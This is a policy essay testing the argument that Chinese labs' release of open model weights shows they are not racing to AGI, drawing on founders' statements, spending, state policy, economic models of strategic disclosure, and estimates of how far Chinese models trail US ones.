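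3. The Chinese government could stop them, but lets them publish.
4. Therefore neither the labs nor the government wants such an advantage.

The conclusion follows if the first premise also covers governments that could order a lab to keep its work secret. But that conclusion is only about dominance, and a lab could want to build AGI first for profit or scientific credit instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would still call that racing if getting there first was the main purpose of the lab's decisions. To conclude that China isn't racing, one also has to assume that dominance is the only reason anyone races to AGI, which is easier to believe of a government than of a startup founder.

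The second premise is only partly true. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, but Alibaba withheld those of Qwen4-Max, and ByteDance and Baidu keep their flagships private. Outsiders also can't tell whether a lab has a better model that it hasn't announced.

The third premise may not stay true. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to review frontier models for security and confine the most sensitive ones to China. Under that policy, the government would hide the models that could give it an advantage. It may already be protecting AI leaders more than model weights. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

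Whether the first premise is true is a theoretical question that depends on what a racing lab would gain and lose by publishing. But people who use the argument usually assume the premise is true.

### Who makes the argument

Arnaud Bertrand's essay *There is no AI race* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. DeepSeek released V4 while Bertrand was writing the essay, and he calls giving the model away the opposite of the American labs' "hoard and dominate" posture. He concludes that China treats AI as a general-purpose technology to share, like electricity. He objects to treating AI as a contest at all, so he doesn't want readers to cheer for China either.

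Bertrand generalizes quickly from one company to a whole country. He also quotes a DeepSeek researcher who wrote, when V4 came out, that "AGI belongs to everyone". This suggests that the researcher wants to share AGI, but also that people at DeepSeek think they are working towards it. Someone could hope to build AGI first and then give it away.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more careful. They think it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing, partly because they don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They don't mention open models here, and they treat the lack of secrecy as one sign among several. Another is that China doesn't talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Beijing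 proposed its export controls the same month the paper appeared, so there is now slightly more evidence of the technology controls they found lacking.

Chinese state media make a similar contrast for their own purposes. Global Times' *China has turned AI into a public good* contrasts China's open models with an American "capital-driven race". But it still describes AI as a race that will be won by whoever creates the broadest prosperity.

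Participants in an online forum discussion, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, drew opposite conclusions from the same models. One commenter noted that people had expected a secretive project like the Manhattan Project and were surprised to get open source. Another, when asked for evidence that China was trying to build AGI, answered that its models were as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's and were open. The models' quality is stronger evidence for that claim than their openness, but even good models don't show that their makers are aiming for AGI.

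### Stronger cases that don't depend on openness

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also conclude that China isn't racing, but mostly for other reasons. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, they write that most of the government's influential advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. It was also unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI, though they did want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. When Zhipu and DeepSeek began to match Western models in 2024, the government promoted adoption more strongly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash programme.

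In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke discuss China's plans for an AI law and its new counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes before turning to open models. They say the government is unlikely to stop supporting open source soon, because China gains goodwill abroad and benefits from what others build on its models. A government that was racing could want those benefits too, so this is a weak argument against racing. Their overall case doesn't depend on this argument. The main limitation of their case is that it concerns the government and doesn't address what the founders of DeepSeek or Moonshot want.

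Another of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors updated the case in 2026. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race in order to win contracts and avoid regulation. The article covers Chinese policy, investment and scientific opinion, but doesn't use open models as evidence. It draws on a paper the two wrote together, so it doesn't independently confirm his view.

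In spring 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer," who claims that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic," who doubts it. They argue about officials, labs, investors and chips, but neither mentions open models. ChinaTalk decided that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI within a few years, and no central push to build it. The Believer's best point was that DeepSeek's success had led to more high-level meetings and new investment.

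ChinaTalk also cautioned against treating China as a single actor, since founders may dream of AGI while officials want practical results. It said the arguments reflected the situation in early 2025, which could change if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources and talk differently about AGI.

### What the founders say they want

Several of the founders have said plainly that they want to build AGI. The table gives statements that ChinaTalk collected for its debate, along with what each company did with a leading model in 2026.

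| Leader | View of AGI | Leading model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" | V4.1 Flash, public |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | The only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years | Kimi K3.1 Pro, public |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Plans for AGI, researches superintelligence and aims "to lead the world" | GLM-5.3, public |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | The company's ultimate goal | Qwen4-Max, private |
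| Robin Li, Baidu | Today's best AI is far from it, and nobody knows how to get there | Ernie 5.0, private |

If the first premise applied to labs, those that want AGI should be more secretive than the others. In the table, however, the three most open companies have leaders who want AGI, while the only leader sceptical of AGI runs a company that keeps its flagship model private. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and startups have other reasons to publish, but the table doesn't support the idea that a lab that publishes its weights must have modest aims.

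According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, DeepSeek representatives tweeted in early 2025 that they intended to build AGI and release it openly. If they meant it, DeepSeek isn't seeking a decisive strategic advantage, since its rivals could download the result, but it could still be trying to build AGI first.

The founders don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Wu described it as AI that can do more than 80% of what humans can do, which is a less demanding definition than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. He wanted it for commercial reasons, arguing that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, AGI would create the world's largest industry.

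A lab can also want AGI without racing to it. Of the statements in the table, only Tang's refers to being ahead of others. By June 2026, DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a domestic stock market listing on pursuing AGI. These plans are signs of ambition and rapid growth, but the relaxed working conditions described in Liang's leaked transcript don't suggest a lab that is racing.

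Talk of AGI can also help a company recruit staff and raise money. That is less of a reason to doubt Liang's early statements, because many Chinese investors didn't share his enthusiasm. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu called people who believed in AGI "delusional", though DeepSeek's success nearly changed his mind about a year later.

### What the companies spend

A company's spending is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches, and Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, a third of what Google spent in 2024.

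The gap has probably grown since then. In early 2026, Brookings put that year's announced AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, an average of about $162 billion each. That average is nine times Alibaba's annual rate under its 2025 plan, and the American companies have since raised their plans.

Low spending doesn't show low ambition if a company can't get enough chips. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate says Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls allowed it. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small sites and left many idle. The Skeptic thinks China lacked an investor who believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together.

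By late 2026, Alibaba had a target on a much larger scale. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a November report on Qwen4-Max, says that the company has made AGI its primary goal and that Wu wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity around the world by 2032. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs about 2 kilowatts, this could power ten million chips:

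20 billion watts / 2,000 watts per chip = 10 million chips

That would be enough for a hundred of the clusters that the Skeptic said nobody in China was building. The target makes it harder to argue that no large Chinese company takes AGI seriously. But Alibaba rents computing power to other businesses, so much of the capacity would serve its customers. Some of that work, such as running a retailer's website from a data centre in Europe, wouldn't bring AGI any closer. The target is also six years away, and Alibaba could miss it.

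Alibaba's recent releases also show how little openness reveals about a lab's aims. Wu had named AGI as the company's ultimate goal by spring 2025. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November. Its stated goal was the same throughout, yet anyone judging by the weights would have thought in August that it wasn't racing and had reason to doubt this in November. The argument from openness is therefore weak when applied to labs. Openness is some evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't want to dominate everyone else, but very little evidence that they don't want to be first.

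### Is the Chinese government racing?

Labs can race to AGI while their government does not. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this point about both China and the United States in the forum discussion. He said some American companies were racing, but the country was not, because government support was far below the level of the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government has even slowed its companies down. Baidu had a first demo of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before it could release it to the public.

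In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American AGI programme, and one of its commissioners told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely looked through the report's 793 pages for evidence that the Chinese state was racing, and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it.

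He suggested testing for state racing by checking whether a government gathers large amounts of computing power into projects that it owns or commissions. Transformer found no concerted effort of this kind in China in 2026. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the new Five-Year Plan gives the central government more control over where companies build data centres, but explains this as a way to make AI cheaper. Deciding where data centres go is very different from assigning their chips to one AGI project.

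Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry, Brookings reports. A government racing to reach AGI within a few years would presumably have let its labs buy as many as they could. A government that expected a longer race might still have limited imports, because having its own chip industry would matter more. The decision is therefore strong evidence that China is not racing to reach AGI within a few years, but weaker evidence that it is not in a longer race.

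Huawei's decision to give DeepSeek fewer chips than larger internet companies also suggests that China is not racing to AGI. If it were, Beijing could have asked Huawei to give DeepSeek priority.

State money is substantial but spread over many fields. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year then planned for Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. The Chinese money was also meant for robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy", which includes drones. Some of it was for computing centres in eight designated regions, which could help a lab build AGI, but that wasn't the programme's main purpose. State-led funds also invested in Zhipu in March 2025, though ChinaTalk considered the sums similar to what the company had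 raised before.

Official language is harder to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's top leaders first used the term in spring 2023, when the Politburo called for developing the technology. A few months later, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained that the term referred to systems that can do several kinds of task, rather than specialised ones. The industry ministry included the field in a round of funding alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, and envisaged data centres with just 1,024 GPUs.

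The wording has changed a little since then. According to Transformer, the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrasing is cautious, and the AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi Jinping called AI's progress staggeringly fast in July, but concluded that China needed laws, monitoring and emergency plans. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

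Many Chinese scientists disagree with American labs about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If officials agree with them, the government's spending on robots and factories could partly be an investment in AGI, and comparisons of spending on language models would not count it. But those investments have obvious economic purposes too, so they are weak evidence of a race.

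Openness adds only a little to this evidence. The government has encouraged companies to publish strong models, which it would be less likely to do if it thought those models could soon give it lasting dominance. But open models give it influence and provide its factories with cheaper AI, so it had reasons to encourage them whatever it thought about AGI. The limits on chip imports are better evidence, because they slowed the labs down.

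The evidence also covers only the government's current policy. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe Washington is already racing.

### Openness as a way to compete

A different objection is that Chinese labs and officials publish models to win a competition that American secrecy isn't suited to. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *Two Loops*, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, likewise calls open models an alternative path to AI leadership. Osaji argues that Beijing is seeking dominance through adoption, and doesn't expect the dominant AI power to be the one with the most powerful model.

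Kyle Chan gives a version of this view in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. Chinese models generally lag behind the best American ones, but he says they offer about 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost. Openness has therefore helped them catch up in number of users, even where they still lag in quality.

This kind of success can give China influence over other governments. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest AI model, partly with government money. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The article warns that an institution that spreads a resource can also ration it. As with Malaysia, though, Beijing could withhold only later versions.

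Some American critics go further and accuse China of "dumping", or selling below cost to drive competitors out of business. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) gives an example of the pressure on prices. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI cut its price by 80%.

If the critics are right that DeepSeek was dumping, openness could be part of a race to AGI. Cheap open models could leave OpenAI and Anthropic with less money for research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as part of racing. But the critics would need evidence that DeepSeek sells at a loss to weaken its rivals, and Liang has denied trying to start a price war.

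Fortune rejects the accusation and says that American policy pushed Chinese companies towards openness. Cheung and Wang also describe Beijing's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders think has left the country about two years behind. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that both motives could apply at once. A lab may publish because it is short of chips, while officials welcome the damage to expensive business models in the US, which restricts those chips.

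Another reply is that a contest over adoption isn't a race to AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the US is pursuing an "elusive AGI finish line" while Chinese companies deploy "good enough" AI on a huge scale. A country could win customers in Asia and Africa for years without getting any closer to AGI. If Williams and Osaji are right, American companies have reason to worry about their markets, but that doesn't show that Beijing is trying to build AGI first.

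The two contests would be harder to separate if reaching AGI first brought no lasting advantage. A writer at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence, and compares this to the United States losing its monopoly on the atomic bomb. On this view, no single milestone decides the competition, which depends on how well each country uses AI over many years. A Chinese government that agreed could be competing as hard as it can and still have little reason to hide its labs' models.

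For commercial rivalry, then, the argument from openness fails altogether, since publishing weights is one of the ways in which the companies compete.

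## Would a lab that was racing publish its weights?

The argument from openness assumes that anyone seeking dominance would keep their best models secret. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no list of labs known to be racing. But economists have long studied when companies in a research race tell their rivals what they have found. In their models, a company's decision to disclose depends heavily on whether it is ahead or behind.

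### When an action reveals intent

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal something that others can't see. In his model of the job market, employers don't know which applicants are productive, but they can see how much education each one has. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1, and a degree costs a productive worker 0.75 in effort and anyone else 1.5. If employers pay 2 to graduates and 1 to everyone else, the two groups choose differently:

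- a productive worker gains from the degree, because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1;
- a less productive worker does not, because 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1.

Employers can then tell the groups apart, which economists call a separating equilibrium. If the degree cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one, and employers would learn nothing about productivity from it. An action is informative when it costs one type of person more than another, regardless of how high the costs are overall.

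Publishing weights is evidence against racing only if a racing lab would lose more by it than a lab that wasn't racing. The large sum DeepSeek spends on training a model before giving the weights away doesn't show this, because a lab has to spend that money whether it is racing or not. The obvious loss would be the lab's lead, but a lab that is behind has no lead over the front-runner.

### Why a company that is behind might publish

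A company that is losing a research race can have a reason to publish. Patent offices reject inventions that are not new or are too obvious given what the public already knows. Gideon Parchomovsky's *Publish or Perish* (2000) argues that a company about to lose a patent race may therefore do better to publish its own results than to try to win. Those results can make the winner's invention too obvious to patent.

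Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, turned this idea into a game between two companies:

1. Each company pays for a first stage of research, which may succeed or fail. Neither sees the other's result.
2. A company whose first stage failed decides whether to publish what it has learned.
3. Both companies can pay for a second stage, which may lead to the patent. A company that is behind can still overtake its rival, but probably won't.

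Publishing reduces the expected value of the patent from x to αx, where α is between 0 and 1. It also lets the company sell products that the patent will no longer cover, which is worth v. If the company is behind and has a probability p of overtaking, secrecy is worth p·x and publishing is worth v + p·αx, before the cost of further research. It should therefore publish if

v > p(1 − α)x

The left side is the company's certain gain, and the right side is its average loss from shrinking a patent it might have won itself.

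Suppose the patent is worth 100 to the company if it overtakes, or 40 if it has also published. Publishing leads to freely available products, which are worth 12 to the company whether or not it overtakes. The company should then publish if its chance of overtaking is below 20%. At a 10% chance, publishing is worth 16 and secrecy 10, while at 30% publishing is worth 24 and secrecy 30.

This partly supports the argument from openness, since the company that publishes is the one with little hope of winning. But it may still be in the race. In the version Lichtman and colleagues work through, it publishes and then pays for the second stage anyway.

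Lichtman and colleagues doubted that companies would often do this. Even a small chance of a valuable patent might be worth more than a share of an open market. American law also favoured the first inventor, who had a year to apply for a patent after someone else published.

The United States changed this rule in 2011 to favour the first inventor to file. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) reports that companies then filed fewer patents in technologies where they were behind and published more scientific papers in those fields, apparently to block competitors. Publishing to block a patent is also common outside the United States. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, covering most of the industrial companies in Germany's leading stock index, and found that 70% of the companies in their sample published some inventions for this purpose.

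Publishing of this kind makes the race last longer. Once a result is public, a company needs a bigger advance to earn a patent (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005, *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*). *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) finds that companies publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. This sets both companies back and gives the one behind time to catch up.

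### What changes without a patent

Publishing can delay the leader in a patent race because it makes a patent harder to get, but it doesn't make AGI harder to build. A lagging AI lab therefore lacks the main motive for publishing in these models. When DeepSeek publishes a training method, OpenAI can use it and keep its own methods secret, so publication is more likely to shorten a race to AGI than to prolong it.

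The leader in a race usually learns little from a weaker model, but the publisher's closest competitors may learn a lot. Moonshot and Z.ai can study DeepSeek V4 Pro as easily as Google can, and DeepSeek would have to beat them too if it wanted to be first. Publishing weights therefore hurts a lagging lab's position in the race, though less than it would hurt the leader's.

If the Chinese government were racing the United States, it could count Moonshot's progress as its own, so it would not mind DeepSeek losing ground to Moonshot. A racing government that was behind might therefore have more reason to tolerate open models than a racing lab would. It could instead make its labs share their work in secret, as in a Manhattan Project, but publication achieves many of the same results without the government having to organise the sharing or force competitors to cooperate.

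However, a shortage of chips gives Chinese labs a reason for secrecy. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers come mainly from computing power and data. A lab with few chips may depend on better methods to compensate, and if it publishes them, a competitor with ten times as many chips can use them too.

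A racing Chinese lab would have good reason to hide its training methods, perhaps more than its weights. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods in detail, which is better evidence against racing than its release of weights. How much better depends on whether American labs had already found similar methods, and outsiders usually can't tell because those labs publish so little.

### What a leader would do

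Lichtman and colleagues show that publishing can help even a company that is ahead, if doing so persuades the follower to give up. In their two numerical examples, each company must pay 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100.

In one example, the leader has a 60% chance of winning and the follower 40%. Publishing raises the follower's chance to 45% but also reduces the patent's expected value to 70. The follower can now expect only 31.5, less than the 35 it would have to spend, so it quits. The leader's expected profit rises from 25 to 35.

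In the other example, the follower has a 20% chance but believes it has 60%. Publishing shows the follower how far behind it is. Publishing also raises its real chance to 30% and lowers the patent's expected value to 85, but a 30% chance at that value still isn't enough for the follower to continue. The leader's expected profit rises from 45 to 50.

Without a patent, publishing would not reduce the value of winning in this way. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the prize kept at 100.

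| Leader's expected profit | Keeps its results secret | Publishes, patent at stake | Publishes, no patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower knows its chances | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Follower overestimates its chances | 45 | 50 | 65 |

Publishing now hurts the leader if the follower knows its chances, because the follower stays in the race and is stronger. If the follower is too optimistic, publishing helps the leader even more than before, because the follower still quits and the prize is intact.

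But an AI lab can discourage an optimistic rival without publishing its weights. Lichtman and colleagues describe an inventor with a secret process for treating metal, who could prove it works by showing people the metal. Patent law would penalise the inventor for selling the metal or using it publicly before applying for a patent, but an AI lab that isn't seeking a patent faces no such penalty. Anthropic can let competitors measure how good Claude is by selling access to it, without giving them the weights.

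Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, studies a race in which both companies can sell what they develop, so his model doesn't need a patent. The leader has an intermediate result and can publish it before the follower decides whether to continue. Publishing shows the follower that the leader is serious, but also helps the follower. If the leader's result is a, the follower's is b, and a is the better of the two, publishing improves the follower's result to

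b + s(a − b)

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how much the follower can learn.

Suppose the follower's result is 0.4, s is 0.5, and finishing the project costs 0.45. Each company's final product is equally likely to be worth anything from its intermediate result up to 1, so the follower's is worth 0.7 on average. If both companies finish, competition leaves each with 60% of its product's value. The follower's expected profit then depends on what the leader does:

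| What the leader does | Follower's result | Follower's expected profit from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Quits | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Continues in secret | 0.4 | −0.03 |
| Publishes a result of 0.5 and continues | 0.45 | −0.015 |
| Publishes a result of 0.8 and continues | 0.6 | 0.03 |

If the leader publishes nothing, the follower has to guess whether the leader has quit, and it will continue if it thinks the chance is more than about 11%. A leader with a result of 0.5 can publish it to make the follower give up. A leader with a result of 0.8 would make a mistake by publishing, because the follower would learn enough to make continuing worthwhile.

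Gill finds that when competition is weak and costs are moderate, the leader publishes promising results but keeps its best ones secret, unless the follower could learn almost nothing from them. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader publishes nothing. The follower already assumes that the leader is continuing, so publishing would help the follower without changing its mind. When costs are high, the leader may publish, because the follower can't afford to continue even with the leader's results.

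Competition would be strongest in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, since the loser would keep almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need to publish their results to prove that they mean to continue, because nobody doubts it. They are also working on much the same technology as their competitors. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) model companies that announce pending patents, and predict that a leader will disclose nothing when a follower's research is very similar to the leader's. Their model isn't about AI, but the same reasoning applies, because a follower can use more of what it learns if it is working on the same thing.

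It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a racing lab keeps secrets if it is clearly ahead. The main exception is when costs are very high, because the leader might then publish to drive rivals out. Training a leading model is expensive, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have kept going despite American labs' much larger budgets, so a leader could hardly count on publishing to make them quit.

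### How much openness should change someone's mind

The same fact, that a lab has published its best weights, can be strong or weak evidence depending on the lab's position. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- a lab that isn't racing publishes with probability 0.8;
- a racing lab that is behind publishes with probability 0.6;
- a racing lab that is ahead publishes with probability 0.1.

Someone who thinks a lab is equally likely to be racing or not, and then sees it publish, should update as follows. If the lab is behind, the probability that it is not racing becomes

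(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

If it is ahead, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

People who start with a different opinion should end with one too.

| Initial probability that the lab is not racing | After it publishes while behind | After it publishes while ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 80% | 84% | 97% |

When a lagging lab publishes, a reader's initial opinion about whether it is racing matters more than the publication. A reader might start out well over 50% confident that the Chinese state isn't racing, because of its spending and its limits on chip imports. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the Communist Party has not clearly said whether it would seek a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and thinks it is mostly interested in specific applications. The reader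 might be less confident that DeepSeek isn't racing, because of what Liang Wenfeng has said about AGI.

The result also depends on how often labs that aren't racing publish their weights. If the need for revenue meant that only 60% of them did, the same share as lagging racers in the example, a lagging lab's openness would be no evidence of whether it was racing.

Further releases also add little evidence. Three independent releases would raise the probability for a lagging lab from 50% to about 70%. But DeepSeek's releases probably all follow from one company policy, so an observer who has seen the first learns little from the third.

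A lab that publishes its weights can stop when its position changes. Bostrom notes that a lab could start out open and close later, and that if it can reverse its openness, being open is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2024 that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational. By that reasoning, a lab that is behind could publish everything today and still intend to keep its first AGI to itself.

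Most Chinese labs are still behind the best American ones, so the 57% figure describes their situation better than the 89% one. A Chinese lab that took a clear lead and kept publishing would be much stronger evidence.

### What publishing does to the race

A lab's motive for publishing is separate from the effect of publishing. Bostrom thinks a single developer's decision to be more open probably speeds up AI progress, because others can use its work instead of repeating it. He is less sure that requiring every developer to be open would do the same, since companies might invest less if they could not profit from their discoveries. Even one lab's openness could slow progress if its free models took enough revenue from companies that would have spent it on research.

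Özcan and colleagues describe open and closed models as advancing "in a tight loop". Within months of R1's release, OpenAI and Anthropic had much better closed models, and DeepSeek then nearly caught up again with an update. This doesn't show that openness caused the rapid progress, because a closed DeepSeek model of the same quality would also have put pressure on the American labs. Openness adds to that pressure by letting many other companies start from DeepSeek's level.

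Bostrom worries mainly that a close race leaves less time for safety. Suppose a lab has built a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it controllable. If the lab has a year's lead, it can take those months, but with a one-month lead it would probably fall behind. The same problem arises if the safety measures make the system slower or less capable.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this trade-off mathematically. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind at all, and if e is 1, it considers such a loss as bad as a disaster.

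When the teams know one another's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ can afford a safety level of at most

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake.

If the lead is 0.6 and enmity is 0.75, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the leader then publishes its work and its lead shrinks to 0.3, it can choose a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

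When a lab in second place publishes, the leader remains as far ahead of it as before. DeepSeek's openness is more likely to increase the number of labs close behind the leader. Bostrom considers this dangerous too, because a larger group is harder to coordinate and more likely to include a team that will proceed without adequate safeguards.

Openness could also make the race safer by reducing enmity. Bostrom expects competitors to take fewer risks if they believe they will share the benefits even when someone else wins. In the example, if enmity and the lead both fell by half, the leader could return to a safety level of 0.8. But for enmity to fall this way, American labs would have to believe that a Chinese winner would share its AGI, and the weights Chinese labs have published so far don't commit them to doing so.

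## Do Chinese labs stay open as they approach the frontier?

If Chinese labs publish their weights because they are behind and have little to lose, they should start keeping their best models private as they catch up. Moonshot came close to the frontier in July 2026, when its Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It still published the model's weights. Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, private in November, when the best American models had pulled further ahead.

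### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier compare different groups of models. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The best Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The estimate uses scores up to December 2025.

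In a newer comparison by Epoch AI, with data to May 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. This doesn't show that China has nearly halved its seven-month lag, because the comparison counts open models from every country and leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.6-Plus. If Meta released the best open model, the open models' lag would shrink even if no Chinese lab had improved. A closed Alibaba model better than any open one would reduce China's lag but not the open models' lag.

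The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months also concerns open models, and only their hacking ability. The Chinese models behind it were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the estimate as a measure of general performance. CAISI, the American testing body, compares Chinese and American models directly, but again on hacking. Its trend lines since early 2025 rise for both, with the Chinese models always lower, according to The Decoder.

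In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited another Epoch estimate, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

| Estimate by | Models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models from any country, early 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
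| UK AISI | Leading open and closed models, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 6 to 7 months |

People can calculate different lags from the same scores because labs launch models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to calculate the lag: count from the American model with the next higher score, count from the one with the next lower score, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those. The blogger prefers the third.

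Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the choice matters. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released November 2025).

- Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.
- Counting from GPT-5, it was more than eight months behind.
- A straight line between the two American models reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the lag just under seven months.

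The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and the much stronger GPT-5.5. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means little.

A small difference in scores can also make a lag look shorter than it is. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. If the best scores on a test were rising by 3% every six months, that difference would amount to a lag of more than five months.

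The gap also varies with the task. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* reproduces a comparison that Moonshot published alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro. In it, DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, a programming test, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 74. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, V4.1 Flash scored 15.7 and Astra scored 68.1.

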